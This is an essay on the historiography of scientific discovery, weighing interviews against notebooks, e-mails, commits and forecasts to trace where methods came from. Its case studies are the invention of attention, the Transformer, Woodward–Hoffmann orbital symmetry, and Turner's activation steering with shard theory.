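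Kragh's rules for conflicting testimony are more useful here. When two accounts disagree, a historian looks for independent evidence that supports one of them. If there is none, the historian can ask which account is more plausible, but sometimes has to leave the question open. A historian should not reject an account just because no other source supports it, since a real discovery in the archives often looks odd at first.

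These rules apply to single statements better than to whole accounts. Bell is the best witness to what she saw on the charts, but not to every discussion of what it meant. Her colleagues left her out of some of those discussions, according to AIP's summary of an interview with her. Two of the people who made a later pulsar discovery recount it in AIP's *Michael Disney* (1976), which comes with a warning that memories differ and can change with time. A tape recorder happened to be running at the telescope that night, and the recording can establish what the astronomers said, though not everything they thought.

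### Attention as its inventors described it in 2014

Attention, the mechanism at the centre of today's large language models, has unusually well-documented origin stories. *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) introduced it on 1 September 2014 to improve translation by neural networks.

In the standard design, a network called the encoder read the source sentence one word at a time and updated a vector (a list of numbers) after each word. Another network, the decoder, wrote the translation using only the encoder's final vector. Everything about the sentence had to fit into that vector, which was the same size however long the sentence was.

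Bahdanau and colleagues kept a vector $h_j$ for every word $j$ of the source. Before writing word $i$ of the translation, the decoder gives each source word a score $e_{ij}$, which a small network computes from $h_j$ and the decoder's current state. It turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted average of the vectors:

$$\alpha_{ij}=\frac{\exp(e_{ij})}{\sum_k \exp(e_{ik})},\qquad c_i=\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,h_j.$$

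If the three words of a source have scores of 2, 1 and 0, their weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the decoder draws mostly on the first word. At the next step it computes new scores and may draw mostly on a different word. The scoring network is trained along with the rest of the model, so nobody has to label which words correspond.

The researchers gave the fixed-length vector as their motive, conjecturing that it was a bottleneck. They cited recent work by their own group in which translations got worse as sentences got longer. They then trained the new design and the old one on sentences of up to 50 words. The new design scored 26.75 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, and the old one scored 17.82. Even when trained only on sentences of up to 30 words, the new design scored higher than the old one trained on up to 50. Its advantage was greatest on long sentences.

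This is almost the order Medawar wanted, with the hypothesis first and the evidence after it. Putting the hypothesis first lets researchers be more honest about having had one, but readers still don't learn how anyone thought of a weighted average or what the group had tried before.

### The e-mail and the podcast

About eight years later, Dzmitry Bahdanau described the origin of attention in an e-mail to Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had asked him about it. Karpathy published the e-mail in December 2024, with permission, because he thought false stories about attention were circulating online.

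Bahdanau wrote that he joined Yoshua Bengio's laboratory in Montreal as an intern. He doubted from the start that one vector could hold a sentence, but he wanted an offer of a PhD place, so he wrote code and fixed bugs. Once he had the offer, he looked for a way around the bottleneck. He first imagined two cursors, one moving through the source and one through the translation, with the model summing over all the paths they could take. Kyunghyun Cho, who worked with him on the project, recognised this as equivalent to an existing model by Alex Graves. This design was too hard to build in the remaining five weeks, so Bahdanau made the cursors move in step, which worked to some extent but seemed inelegant. He then thought of letting the decoder learn where to look. He said that translation exercises at school had partly inspired this, because the eyes move back and forth between the two texts.

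Cho gave his own version in the Super Data Science Podcast episode *Attention, World Models and the Future of AI* (March 2026). He recalled that Bengio came to his desk with four possible topics, three of which Cho could remember, and that he chose machine translation without knowing anything about it. Bengio kept sending him interns, and one morning Bahdanau arrived with an idea and explained it on paper. Cho said he could sense about halfway through the explanation that it would work, and they had it running three or four days later.

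| Point | Paper, 2014 | E-mail, about 2022 | Cho, 2026 | What a reader can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whose idea it was | Not stated, but Bahdanau is first author | Bahdanau's | Bahdanau's | Both later accounts agree |
| Competition from Google | Cites Google's paper, still under review | Google was ahead, with eight processors to their one | The same | The 2014 citation shows that they knew of the work |
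| The problem | A fixed-length vector | The same | Networks that were hard to train and scale | The paper supports the e-mail |
| Graves's earlier work | Cites a similar mechanism for handwriting | Bahdanau may have read the handwriting paper | Not mentioned | The authors knew the paper by September 2014 |
| The word "attention" | In one paragraph about the decoder | Bengio added it late, to the conclusion | Not discussed | The conclusion doesn't contain it |
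| Earlier designs | Not mentioned | Two versions with cursors | Not mentioned | Old code or messages, if they survive |
| What suggested the final step | Not mentioned | School exercises | An idea Bahdanau brought in one morning | Probably nothing, unless he told someone then |

Cho's agreement about whose idea it was is good evidence, because it went against his own interest. He said that he had also come in that morning with an idea, but that it was so primitive by comparison that he never mentioned it. The two accounts of the final step are also compatible, since Cho could be recalling the end of the process that Bahdanau described, without the cursors. If so, he remembered a long process as one scene, a pattern Holmes noticed in the scientists he interviewed. Cho's sense of instant conviction closely resembles the biochemist's thirty seconds. He may well have felt it, but people also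 expect such a moment in a story of discovery.

Bahdanau's mistake about the word "attention" is small. He may have been right that Bengio added it in a late revision but wrong about where. The published text can't confirm Bengio's role because it doesn't show who wrote each sentence.

Bahdanau's account of his doubts is more revealing. The paper cites the group's measurements in support of the conjecture about the bottleneck, while Bahdanau wrote in the e-mail that he already disliked the single vector when he joined. These are the two repertoires that Gilbert and Mulkay described. Both accounts can be true, since a newcomer's hunch can make a group take its own measurements more seriously.

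Cho's explanation differs more, because he presented attention as an answer to vanishing gradients. Training passes an error signal back from a network's output towards its input, and the signal tends to shrink at each step. In the old design, the signal from a translated word had to travel back through the whole encoder to reach the first source word. Attention gives it a shortcut through the weighted average. The explanation makes technical sense, but in 2014 the three authors discussed vanishing gradients only when describing a standard component. Cho may have remembered a concern that didn't appear in the paper, or he may have described the method in terms that became natural later. The paper is better evidence of the motive because they wrote it at the time, although it too is an argument for the method.

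### What the interviewer added

The podcast also shows how an account can become stronger during a conversation. Cho first said that he had read some textbooks and old papers on translation, but that reading too much can make researchers see constraints that no longer apply. About ten minutes later, the host, Jon Krohn, remarked that the group had mostly avoided the literature, and Cho agreed. The 2014 paper's references include a textbook on statistical translation and several papers on it. Cho also recalled thinking that nobody in the laboratory, including Bengio, knew anything about the subject, but Bengio had published an influential neural language model in 2003, which the three authors cite.

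At another point, Cho said that researchers could already recognise objects in images with very deep networks by 2013 or 2014. Krohn soon summarised him as saying that attention had helped with machine vision, which was struggling with vanishing gradients, and Cho replied "Absolutely, absolutely". He probably meant to agree with the general point. But someone who quoted only that exchange would make him seem to endorse a claim that he hadn't made and that fits poorly with what he had just said. In any interview, an answer that only accepts the interviewer's wording is therefore weaker evidence than a claim the interviewee introduced.

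### Did Graves's work influence attention?

Graves's 2013 handwriting model also took a weighted average of vectors for its input, the letters to be written. Its weights came from bell-shaped curves that could move only forwards along the text. Bahdanau and colleagues called this a similar approach and explained that a translation model needs to move in both directions because word order differs between languages. They noted the similarity without saying whether Graves's paper had given them any ideas, as is usual in a section on related work.

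The e-mail makes influence more plausible, because Bahdanau thought he might have read the paper after Cho pointed out the connection with Graves and before he thought of the final design. He did not remember taking the idea from it, but this is weak evidence against influence, since people in experiments often fail to notice a hint. The school exercises are somewhat more credible as a source because they are unexpected. Bahdanau's paper also uses the word "search" to describe the method, which fits the picture of eyes moving over a text. Neither point rules out Graves as the source of the mechanism.

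Bahdanau said attention was a nearly obvious idea that somebody would soon have found without him, and pointed out that Graves and colleagues published the same idea in another model about six weeks later. The claim goes against his own interest, since it makes his contribution look less necessary. Graves's 2013 handwriting paper supports the claim better than the later publication does, because Graves cannot have borrowed from Bahdanau's paper before it existed.

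Bahdanau also drew a lesson in the e-mail, that ambitious applied projects can do more for fundamental technology than theorising. His story that attention grew out of a deadline and a translation project suits that lesson, just as Cho's story of a sudden insight suited his argument in the podcast that researchers should learn to produce such insights more often. This doesn't mean that either man invented anything, since people choose examples that support what they believe and then tell the parts that fit.

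### The Transformer in the hallway

In *Attention Is All You Need*, Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) built the Transformer, a network that relies on attention alone and has no recurrent part. In the abstract they describe the existing models, propose a simpler one, and report that it translates better and takes much less time to train. They don't describe how they arrived at it. However, a footnote lists who did what and credits Jakob Uszkoreit with proposing that attention replace recurrent networks.

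Journalists later told livelier versions of the story, which differ in their details. In 2023, Madhumita Murgia opened an article in the *Financial Times* with Uszkoreit and Ashish Vaswani talking in a Google hallway in early 2017, when Noam Shazeer overheard them and joined in. In Steven Levy's 2024 account in *Wired*, Shazeer was passing a colleague's workspace when he overheard a conversation about the idea, and he remembered the speakers as Vaswani and Niki Parmar. The difference hardly matters for the method, but it shows that two good reporters who interview members of the same small team can get different versions of a scene that everyone agrees was important.

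Levy also described a design document, "Transformers: Iterative Self-Attention and Processing for Various Tasks", that Uszkoreit, Vaswani and Illia Polosukhin wrote before Shazeer joined. It ended with a cartoon of six of the toy robots called Transformers. If Levy described it accurately, the project had a name and a written plan before the chance encounter in the hallway, and the three men were already thinking about more than translation, although translation dominates the published experiments. The name would also have been linked from early on to the toys, which Uszkoreit later said he remembered fondly.

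The planning document doesn't show what made Uszkoreit think attention could replace recurrence, because people usually write a plan after they have the idea. Most readers also know the document only through Levy, who chose which details to report and was likely to include one as vivid as its cartoon of fighting robots.

### Where laboratories tell their stories

Companies now develop many of the best-known AI methods, and they describe how those methods came about in other outlets as well as journals. Incentives differ between these outlets, though nobody seems to have measured by how much.

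A launch post announces a method or product to people who might use it, so its writers tend to present the method's advantages as reasons for inventing it. In Google's August 2017 post about the Transformer, Uszkoreit explained that recurrent networks need many steps to connect distant words, while the Transformer needs few and suits modern chips. These may have been the original reasons, but he would have had to mention them anyway because they were the selling points, so the post adds little evidence about motive.

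Podcast guests are expected to tell a good story, which may discourage them from admitting that they no longer remember something. Krohn introduced Cho as one of the most brilliant guests he could hope for and later complimented him on how well he told the story. The format is still useful to historians, because Cho spoke at length and included details that a paper would have no room for, such as the topics he turned down.

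Speakers at anniversaries and prize ceremonies are expected to express gratitude and present the work as important. Potter (1983), in *Speaking and Writing Science*, criticised three researchers who had used a few lines from a speech at a Nobel ceremony as evidence of what physicists once took for granted. He argued that such a speech is designed for the occasion and makes the achievement look worthy of the prize. He was right that the speech alone was not enough evidence for the claim, though the claim may still be true. An event's sponsor can also affect what speakers say. In March 2024 the head of Nvidia, whose chips run most Transformers, interviewed seven of the eight inventors on stage at his company's conference. Some speakers do bring evidence. When Ilya Sutskever accepted an award in December 2024 for the Google translation paper that had worried the Montreal group, he showed slides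 from his original talk ten years earlier and pointed out what had been wrong in them.

A laboratory writes its recruitment page to persuade applicants that good ideas come from working there. It therefore has reason to credit its culture, its freedom or its founders' vision for a method, and little reason to mention a rival's paper or a web forum. On its own, such a page is nearly worthless as evidence of what inspired a method, though it can contain useful facts, such as who worked there and when.

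Companies may also review what their researchers write. In December 2020, Reuters reported that Google had begun requiring researchers to consult legal, policy and public relations teams about papers on sensitive topics. A senior manager told researchers writing about recommendation systems to "take great care to strike a positive tone", and they removed all references to Google products. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had tightened its checks and could hold back strategically important papers on generative AI for six months. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's architecture and training method from its 2023 technical report, citing competition and safety.

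These rules mean that a company paper may reflect decisions by people not listed as authors. None of the rules covers how authors describe the origin of an idea, and there is no public evidence that a reviewer made anyone delete such a description.

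## What drafts, messages and other dated records can settle

By the time a company reviews a paper, the project has usually produced months of design documents, messages, code and drafts, nearly all dated. To check a claim of inspiration against these records, a reader needs evidence that the author knew of the earlier idea before the method took shape and that the idea affected some design choice. Most records establish dates well but give little evidence of why the researchers made a particular choice.

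| Record | Can it show that the author had met the idea? | How well does it fix the date? | Can it show that the idea shaped a design choice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notebook | Yes, if the author made notes on it | Usually to the day | Sometimes, if it includes rejected options and reasons |
| Design document | Often | To the day, if the edit history survives | It gives the reasons team members offered each other |
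| Chat and e-mail | Yes, especially when someone shares a link | To the minute | Sometimes, when both a suggestion and the reply survive |
| Code commits | Rarely | Fairly well, but authors can alter the dates | They show what changed and in what order, seldom why |
| Successive versions of a preprint | Yes, by citation | Only from the first posting | Rarely, since the design is usually finished |
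| Forum posts | Yes | To the minute, apart from later edits | Sometimes, if the author was working out the design there |
| Recorded talks | Yes | To the day | Sometimes, if the talk came before the results |
| Dated predictions | Yes, if they use the theory's terms | To the day | Rarely, though they show what the author expected |
| Papers from lawsuits | As well as the originals could | As well as the originals could | Rarely, unless the case is about who invented what |

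Programmers save their changes as commits, each with a date and a short message. If a team's commits showed that someone added a KL penalty the morning after a training run produced gibberish, that would be decent evidence that the gibberish prompted the penalty, but the programmer might have been meaning to add one for months. The dates can also be wrong, because Git, the software most teams use, takes them from the programmer's own computer and lets anyone change them. Laboratories often publish their code as a single commit, which leaves outsiders no history to read.

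arXiv, the server where most AI researchers post preprints, keeps every version of a paper. If a citation to a theory first appears in the third version, the authors may have added it because a reader complained, after they had finished the method. The reader could also have reminded them of a source they had forgotten. The public versions begin only when the authors think the paper is ready, so if Bengio added the word "attention" before the first posting, as he may have done, they can't confirm it.

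Forum posts can show that someone knew a theory long before they cited it in a paper. Museion's *Oral history on its way to insignificance*, an essay by a historian of recent science, suggests that online history is more relevant than interviews for understanding the contemporary world. But posts can't show what people who only read the forum knew.

A talk given before the results are known is useful evidence of what inspired a method because the speaker doesn't yet know which reasons will look good. Dated predictions, such as those the alignment researcher Alex Turner has published, have the same advantage, but they don't prove that a theory inspired the method, because someone can use a theory to predict the results of a method they found elsewhere.

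Lawsuits can make private records public. Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI led to the release of e-mails that its founders exchanged in the company's early years. The e-mails reveal much more about money, control and how open the founders meant to be than about where the company's methods came from. Patent disputes deal more directly with the origins of ideas. Until 2013 the United States gave a patent to whoever had invented something first, and courts would not rely on an inventor's word alone for when the idea came. They required independent evidence, such as a notebook page that a colleague had read, signed and dated. Such a page shows when the inventor had the idea, but it may not show what suggested it.

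### A meeting that nobody remembers

In the early 1960s, chemists could not explain a pattern in reactions that turn chain-shaped molecules into rings. As the ring closes, the two ends of the chain twist, either in the same direction or in opposite directions. Which one happens depends on how many electrons take part, and it switches when light drives the reaction instead of heat. Robert Woodward, the leading organic chemist of the time, and Roald Hoffmann, a young theorist, explained the pattern using the symmetry of the molecules' orbitals, the regions their electrons occupy. Their paper reached its journal on 30 November 1964.

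For *Woodward–Hoffmann's Stereochemistry of Electrocyclic Reactions*, Seeman (2015) traced the work by spending five days with Hoffmann going through Hoffmann's laboratory notebooks. Page 80 of one notebook is dated May 5 and has the words "Talk with Woodward & Applequist", with sketches of the puzzling reactions. Neither Hoffmann nor Douglas Applequist, a visiting chemist whose course Hoffmann was attending, remembers the meeting.

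Hoffmann had given a different account in a 1981 lecture and a 1983 interview, saying that Applequist described the problem to him privately in April 1964 and that he met Woodward only after finishing several important calculations. The notebook contradicts the claim about the calculations, because all of Hoffmann's recorded work on the problem comes after page 80. The claim about Applequist may be partly true. Hoffmann's notes on Applequist's course, from before 27 April, include two of the three types of reaction sketched on page 80. He had therefore seen those two before Woodward presented them to him as a problem, and could later have confused the course with a private conversation.

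The notebook can be used to correct the order of events, but it doesn't show who contributed what at the meeting. One sketch on page 80 already applies the orbital idea to a single reaction. Hoffmann did not use this idea until late in the work, and Seeman credits Woodward with bringing it to the paper.

E. J. Corey, another Harvard chemist, wrote in 2004 that he had suggested the idea to Woodward on 4 May 1964, the day before the notebook entry. According to Hoffmann, Corey has also called the date on page 80 "fictitious", but he declined to tell Seeman why. Hoffmann added the year to the page in about 2004, but the day and month were already there. Even if the entry is what it appears to be, it can't settle Corey's claim, because Hoffmann's notebook would look the same whether or not Corey had talked to Woodward the day before.

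### Gaps in the files

Much of the talk that shapes a method is never recorded. Two people at a whiteboard or on a video call can settle a design in ten minutes, and the only trace may be a commit that afternoon. Written conversations disappear too. In 2023 a federal judge in an antitrust case criticised Google for letting employees decide whether to keep chats that its system otherwise deleted after 24 hours.

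People wrote the surviving documents with particular readers in mind. A team that writes a design document to get computing time, for example, may give the reasons that managers are likely to accept. In *Research Interviews in Historical Practice* (Keuck and de Chadarevian, 2025), de Chadarevian, who has interviewed biologists since the 1990s, pointed out that people produce written sources in a particular context and with a particular aim, just as they do interviews. She added that writing has an air of authority that interviews lack.

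What survives of a document can even depend on who was meant to read it. A retired British civil servant told Myelnikov (2026, *Where Do We Fit?*) that photocopiers in the 1980s did not clearly reproduce handwritten notes in pink ink. Officials could use pink ink to limit who saw a comment, so a historian with only the photocopy may miss it. A private message about a shared document could have the same effect today.

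Records are more likely to omit some subjects than others. *Learning with Patient Campaigners About a German Drug Scandal* describes archives in which people were evasive about abortion, which was considered shameful, and about informal practices such as prescribing drugs for unapproved purposes. Borrowing an idea from an unfashionable forum is much less embarrassing, but a researcher might still mention it over lunch and leave it out of a project plan.

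Whoever holds the files decides which ones to release. OpenAI published a few of the founders' e-mails in March 2024 to answer Musk's complaint, and his side filed others later that year. Each side had a reason to choose messages that helped it. Even genuine, correctly dated e-mails can therefore misrepresent how often the founders said such things.

### Taking documents to the interview

Interviews can fill some of these gaps and occasionally correct the written record. Ockert (2019), in *How Oral History Opens Up the Past*, interviewed several television producers and found that a journal article had misdescribed the chain of command on one programme. The producers had an advantage over the article's author because they had worked there, and they were contradicting a later account rather than a document from the time.

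More often, witnesses supply what nobody wrote down. When de Chadarevian began her most recent round of interviews, there were very few records. She wanted to know how people had carried out procedures, why they had begun certain projects and how collaborations had started. Myelnikov helped run a group interview with the scientists who had cloned Dolly the sheep. They discussed whether cloning her from adult cells had mattered more for biology than the earlier cloning of two less famous sheep from embryonic cells. He found signs of informal debates that were not obvious in the published literature.

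The choice of interviewee also matters. The key figures in a discovery have often published their recollections, and de Chadarevian finds that they tend to repeat those versions in interviews. Technicians and others who stayed in the background often have something fresher to say. In an AI project, that might be an engineer who ran the failed experiments and has never been interviewed.

Historians get more from a witness when they bring documents. *A fight worth remembering*, a study of activism by former mental patients, describes how old papers revived participants' memories and helped them explain the order of events and their motives. In *The conflict of memories and documents*, Hoddeson (2006) considered what to do when memories and documents disagree. Leber (2025), in *Eine Kontroverse auf Tape*, summarises her approach as treating the interviewee as wearing a "mask", a practised public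 self, over a more authentic "face". An interviewer who uses documents skilfully, sometimes collaborating and sometimes confronting, can get behind the mask to memories that depart from the practised story. Myelnikov adds that Hoddeson sees conflicts between memories and documents as a reason to question both the testimony and the archive.

Researchers who reread an old memo may remember what they were thinking, or they may only infer it from the memo, and they may not be able to tell which. If they inferred it, their account will match the memo only because it came from the memo. An interviewer can reduce this problem by asking the question and recording the answer before showing them the memo. If the memo then confirms what they said, the agreement is much stronger evidence.

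### Combining testimony and records

Likelihood ratios give a way to combine evidence of such different kinds. The ratio for a piece of evidence $E$ and a hypothesis $H$ is

$$\mathrm{LR}=\frac{P(E\mid H)}{P(E\mid \text{not }H)},$$

where $P(E\mid H)$ is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. To use the ratio, a reader converts the prior probability $p$ (the probability before seeing the evidence) into odds, $p/(1-p)$, multiplies the odds by the ratio, and converts the result back into a probability by dividing the new odds by one plus themselves.

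In this invented example, an author develops a method that keeps a model close to its starting point, and years later she says that the theory of quantilizers influenced it. Before hearing this, a reader thinks there is a 0.30 probability that it did, which is odds of about 0.43. The reader judges that the author would be only twice as likely to credit the theory if it had influenced the method as if it hadn't, because politeness or faulty memory could also lead her to credit it. The odds double to 0.86, and the probability rises to about 0.46.

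The reader then finds a memo that she wrote before the first results. In it she proposes a cap on how much more likely any output can become, and defends it with the argument about average harm that is specific to quantilizers. If such a memo is ten times as likely when the influence was real as when it was not, the odds that it was real rise to about 8.6 to 1, a probability of about 0.90.

The memo is such strong evidence because it is specific and early. If it had only proposed some limit on how far probabilities could move, she might have got the idea from proximal policy optimisation, and a ratio of two would be more reasonable, giving a probability of about 0.63. If she had written it after the method worked, she might have been looking for a justification.

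How she or anyone else found the memo matters too. Suppose members of her team would mention quantilizers in one message out of 5,000 even if the theory had no influence on their work. Someone who searched 10,000 messages for the word would then have an 86 per cent chance of finding at least one mention. Even if a real influence made a mention certain, finding one would be less than 1.2 times as likely with the influence as without it. A memo that sets out the whole argument is much less likely to turn up by chance.

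The same calculation applies when the records contain no trace of an influence. Suppose a real influence would leave a trace in the available files with probability $s$, and no trace would appear otherwise. The likelihood ratio for finding nothing is then $1-s$. If the reader has a complete notebook in which the author wrote down nearly everything she read, $s$ might be 0.8, and finding nothing would lower the prior of 0.30 to about 0.08. If the reader has only a few dozen e-mails that a company chose to release, $s$ might be 0.1, and the probability would fall only to 0.28. Outsiders who study an AI laboratory usually have records closer to the second kind.

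### Witnesses who share a source

A reader can multiply likelihood ratios only if each one accounts for what is already known. The memo's ratio should compare how likely the memo is with and without the influence, given that the author has credited the theory. Accounting for that credit makes little difference for a memo written years earlier, but a great deal for another interview with the same person.

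Suppose the author gives a second interview. Having told the story once, she will probably tell it again even if it is wrong. If she has a 0.95 chance of repeating it when the influence was real and a 0.90 chance when it wasn't, the ratio is about 1.06, and the probability that the influence was real rises from 0.46 to about 0.475. Someone who treated each interview as new evidence with a ratio of two would reach 0.93 after five interviews in all, more than the reader had with the memo. With the smaller ratio for each repetition, five interviews give about 0.52.

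Nor does a co-author count as a fresh witness if he has heard her tell the story. Say that, from his own memory, he would confirm it with probability 0.6 if it were true and 0.2 if it were false. That is a ratio of three, enough to raise 0.46 to 0.72. But if there is an 80 per cent chance that he is only repeating what she has told him, true or not, the ratio becomes

$$\frac{0.8+0.2\times0.6}{0.8+0.2\times0.2}=\frac{0.92}{0.84}\approx1.1,$$

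and the probability reaches only 0.48.

Written histories can share a source in the same way. According to *The Perils of Autobiography*, much of the historical writing about Carl Rogers, the psychologist who developed person-centred therapy, relies on his own recollections, which historians have rarely checked against other evidence. Biographies that repeat the same recollection don't independently confirm it. Rogers himself doubted how well people remember their own motives.

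Inventors remember more when interviewed together because they remind each other of things, but, as Myelnikov notes, the group can also influence what each of them says. A historian who wants independent accounts should collect them separately before bringing the inventors together.

Details sometimes reveal whether witnesses are independent. If two people give the same wrong date for a meeting, one probably got it from the other or both got it from the same source. A detail that only one of them could know suggests a separate memory. Bahdanau's e-mail about attention had been public for more than a year when Cho recorded his podcast, so Cho may have read it, and his agreement about whose idea it was is less independent than it looks. But Cho also describes an idea of his own that he brought in that morning and never mentioned, and he can't have learned about that from Bahdanau.

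The author's motives also affect the calculation. In the example, suppose she now works for an institute that promotes quantilizers, and would credit them with probability 0.9 if they had influenced her and 0.75 if they hadn't. The ratio for her statement falls from 2 to 1.2, so it raises the prior of 0.30 only to 0.34. The memo would still raise the probability to 0.84 if she had no such motive when she wrote it. But if she had addressed the memo to a funder known to like the theory, she might have used the theory's argument for that reason alone. If that reduced the memo's ratio from 10 to 2, the probability would be about 0.51.

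## Activation steering and the claim that shard theory led to it

Alex Turner has left unusually good evidence about how activation steering began. He helped develop the method, which changes what a neural network does by editing its internal activity while it runs. He says he would not have tried it without shard theory, which he also helped develop. He said this soon after publishing the first results, and he had already written dated forecasts about the method by then.

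### Shard theory

Quintin Pope and Turner set out shard theory in 2022 as an informal account of how people and trained AI systems come to value things. On this account, a reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. After many rewards, an agent has several sets of such computations, called shards, and each influences its behaviour mainly in situations like those that formed it. An agent rewarded for finding cheese might have one shard that draws it towards nearby cheese and another that draws it towards the place where cheese used to be. The usual contrast is with an agent that pursues a single fixed objective in every situation.

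Shard theory suggests what to look for inside a network. Different situations should activate different goals, the history of rewards should help predict which ones, and each goal should consist of smaller circuits that researchers can alter separately. But nobody has turned these claims into mathematics. Turner conceded in a forum comment that it may have been a mistake to call the ideas a theory, because they did not yet yield precise predictions. On its *Team Shard* recruitment page for winter 2027, MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to alignment research with mentors, still invites applicants to help formalise the theory. The theory is loose enough that people can reasonably disagree about whether a given experiment follows from it.

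### The cheese vector

In early 2023, Turner and a small team at MATS studied a network that Lauro Langosco and colleagues had trained to solve mazes. During training, the network earned a reward for reaching a piece of cheese, which was always in the top-right 5-by-5 block of squares. When the cheese could be anywhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes went to the top right instead.

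Turner, Mini and colleagues (2023), in the forum post *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, explained how to make the network ignore the cheese without retraining it. They ran it on two pictures of the same maze, one with cheese and one without. At a layer about halfway through, they recorded the activations, which are the numbers a layer computes and passes on. The difference between the two recordings is the cheese vector:

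$$v=a_{\text{cheese}}-a_{\text{no cheese}}.$$

Each time the network then chose a move in that maze, they replaced its activations $a$ at that layer with

$$a'=a+\alpha v,\qquad \alpha=-1,$$

and let the later layers continue as usual. In the post's toy example, a layer has just two activations. They are $(1,3)$ with cheese and $(0,2)$ without, so the vector is $(1,1)$. If the activations at some other square are $(0,0)$, the edit changes them to $(-1,-1)$. The real layer has 32,768 activations.

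The team recorded both runs with the mouse on its starting square. On that square, subtracting the vector gives the activations for a maze without cheese. This wasn't guaranteed elsewhere in the maze, but the edit usually worked there too. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, the paper that followed in October, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) tested the edit in 100 mazes. At the fork between the paths to the cheese and the corner, subtracting the vector made the network much less likely to choose the cheese. Adding the vector made no difference. Peli Grietzer had proposed that subtracting the vector hid the cheese from the network. If so, a vector from one maze should also work in another with the cheese in the same place, and the team found that it did. If Grietzer was right, the experiment is weaker evidence for separable goals than the team had hoped.

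Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) applied the same arithmetic to text in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*. They ran GPT-2 on the words "Love" and "Hate" separately, subtracted the second set of activations from the first, and added a multiple of the difference to the model's activations while it continued a new prompt. After "I hate you because", the steered model wrote "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". When they added a vector for weddings at the best layer, more than 90 per cent of the model's continuations contained wedding-related words, compared with about 2 per cent without the vector.

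Researchers still use and modify the method, as in *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) and *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026). *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, treats adding a scaled vector as the typical approach. However, when Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared steering methods on two Gemma models in *AXBENCH*, prompting controlled the models better than any of the steering methods.

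### What Turner said in 2023

A reader of the March 2023 post commented that they couldn't see what the work had to do with shard theory, apart from the team's name, Team Shard. Turner replied that he "would not have tried this project or its interventions" without the theory. He wrote that he had found it very helpful throughout and had some sense that it had led him to the facts faster. He added that he had not yet carefully worked out how much credit it deserved, and that the answer would depend on his preregistered predictions and reasoning.

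He had first tried the cheese vector only that January, so he had little time to forget anything. But he was defending a theory he had helped create to someone who doubted its relevance, and his answer was predictable from the team's name. The caveat makes his reply somewhat more credible, because someone who only wanted to promote the theory didn't need to add it.

In the post itself, Turner named a different source for the cheese vector, writing that the idea was "Inspired by the 'truth vector' work". He probably meant a December 2022 paper by Collin Burns and colleagues, which Mini and colleagues later listed among their references. Burns and colleagues gave a language model pairs of statements that differed only in the answer to a question, and looked for a direction in its activations that separated true statements from false ones. The cheese vector is also a direction in activations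 that comes from a pair of inputs differing in one respect. But Burns and colleagues used their direction to read information from a network, while Turner used his to change a network's behavior.

This attribution is better evidence than the comment about what suggested the vector. It names a specific work, the details match, and it credits people outside the team. The post's line "Who cares about a lit review or some fancy theory" is mostly a boast about working fast and shouldn't count for much against the comment.

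The two statements are compatible if shard theory gave Turner his reason to study this network and the truth vector then gave him the idea for the intervention. In that case he could rightly say that he would not have tried the intervention without the theory, because he would not have been studying the network. If he meant that the theory suggested subtracting one set of activations from another, the post doesn't support that claim.

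### What the predictions establish

Turner was right that predictions could help settle the matter, provided that someone recorded the reasoning behind them. One of his own predictions did come from the theory. Before the project began, he proposed testing whether the network would be more likely to go for cheese that looked close, even when the number of steps to reach it was the same. An agent that aimed only to reach its reward quickly would go by the number of steps, but one whose cheese shard responds to the sight of nearby cheese might also be influenced by straight-line distance.

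The team found the effect in its first analysis. In a second set of 10,000 runs, straight-line distance didn't help in some of the regressions, and the team couldn't say why. Even a perfect result would show only that the theory had shaped the study of the network's behaviour, because the prediction doesn't involve editing activations.

Shortly before releasing its results, the team published a list of questions and invited readers to forecast the answers. One asked whether the network's shards were roughly separate from its other abilities, so that someone could change its goal without harming its skill at mazes. If Turner had reasoned this way before he tried the cheese vector, that would be good evidence that the theory had suggested it, but the list can't show what he expected in January. The team wrote it after finishing the first phase of experiments, and Turner later said he had included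 some questions to stop readers from guessing what the team had found.

His best-known predictions are about language models. Early in the project he gave a 60 per cent probability that the technique, which he then called algebraic value editing, could quickly remove or modify a language model's values without further training. On 4 March he cut this to 35 per cent because several other vectors had failed in the maze. On 9 March he raised it to 65 per cent, citing further results and related work he had just learned about.

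In his follow-up post of 31 March, Turner described one of those results, a vector that drew the network towards the top-right corner. A teammate had argued that if the technique was as general as Turner thought, there should be more than one such vector in the maze setting. Turner gave himself a day to find another, and his first attempt worked. He based it on Grietzer's observation that the network tended more strongly towards the corner when a path led all the way to it.

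These forecasts are evidence of foresight, but they are almost no evidence of where the method came from, because Turner made even the earliest one after the cheese vector had worked. They would support the theory's role if he had derived them from it, but every reason he recorded for changing his mind was an experiment or someone else's research. He also wrote in the follow-up post that he was "(theoretically) confused why any of this works", and asked why information about the corner was not tangled up with information about the walls. This was an awkward admission for a co-author of shard theory, and it is good evidence that the theory had not led him to expect the result.

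People who explained the result differently were at least as optimistic as Turner. One reader of the follow-up post thought the new vector changed what the network perceived rather than what it valued, and gave an 85 per cent chance that at least one such vector would work in a language model; another reader gave 90 per cent. Their question was easier than Turner's, they had seen more evidence than he had in January, and they knew his team was already testing GPT-2. Still, people evidently didn't need shard theory to expect the method to work in language models.

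Turner returned to his forecast in 2024, after Anthropic released Golden Gate Claude, a version of its model that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge. In a comment under the original post, he wrote that he had been "extremely prescient", said that people were not citing the team's two papers enough, and gave the references. The forecast deserves some credit, though 60 per cent is only ten percentage points above a coin toss. Anthropic also found its steering direction with a different technique, so its demonstration supports the forecast only broadly.

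Turner's one clear mistake in that comment was to say that he had made the forecast well before anyone ran steering vectors on language models. Other researchers had done so in 2022, and he had described their work in the March 2023 post. In May 2023 his team had stated its priority more carefully, saying that others had already steered language models by adding vectors to their activations, but that the team was the first to do it without using optimisation to find the vectors. He may have had this narrower claim in mind a year later and left out the qualification.

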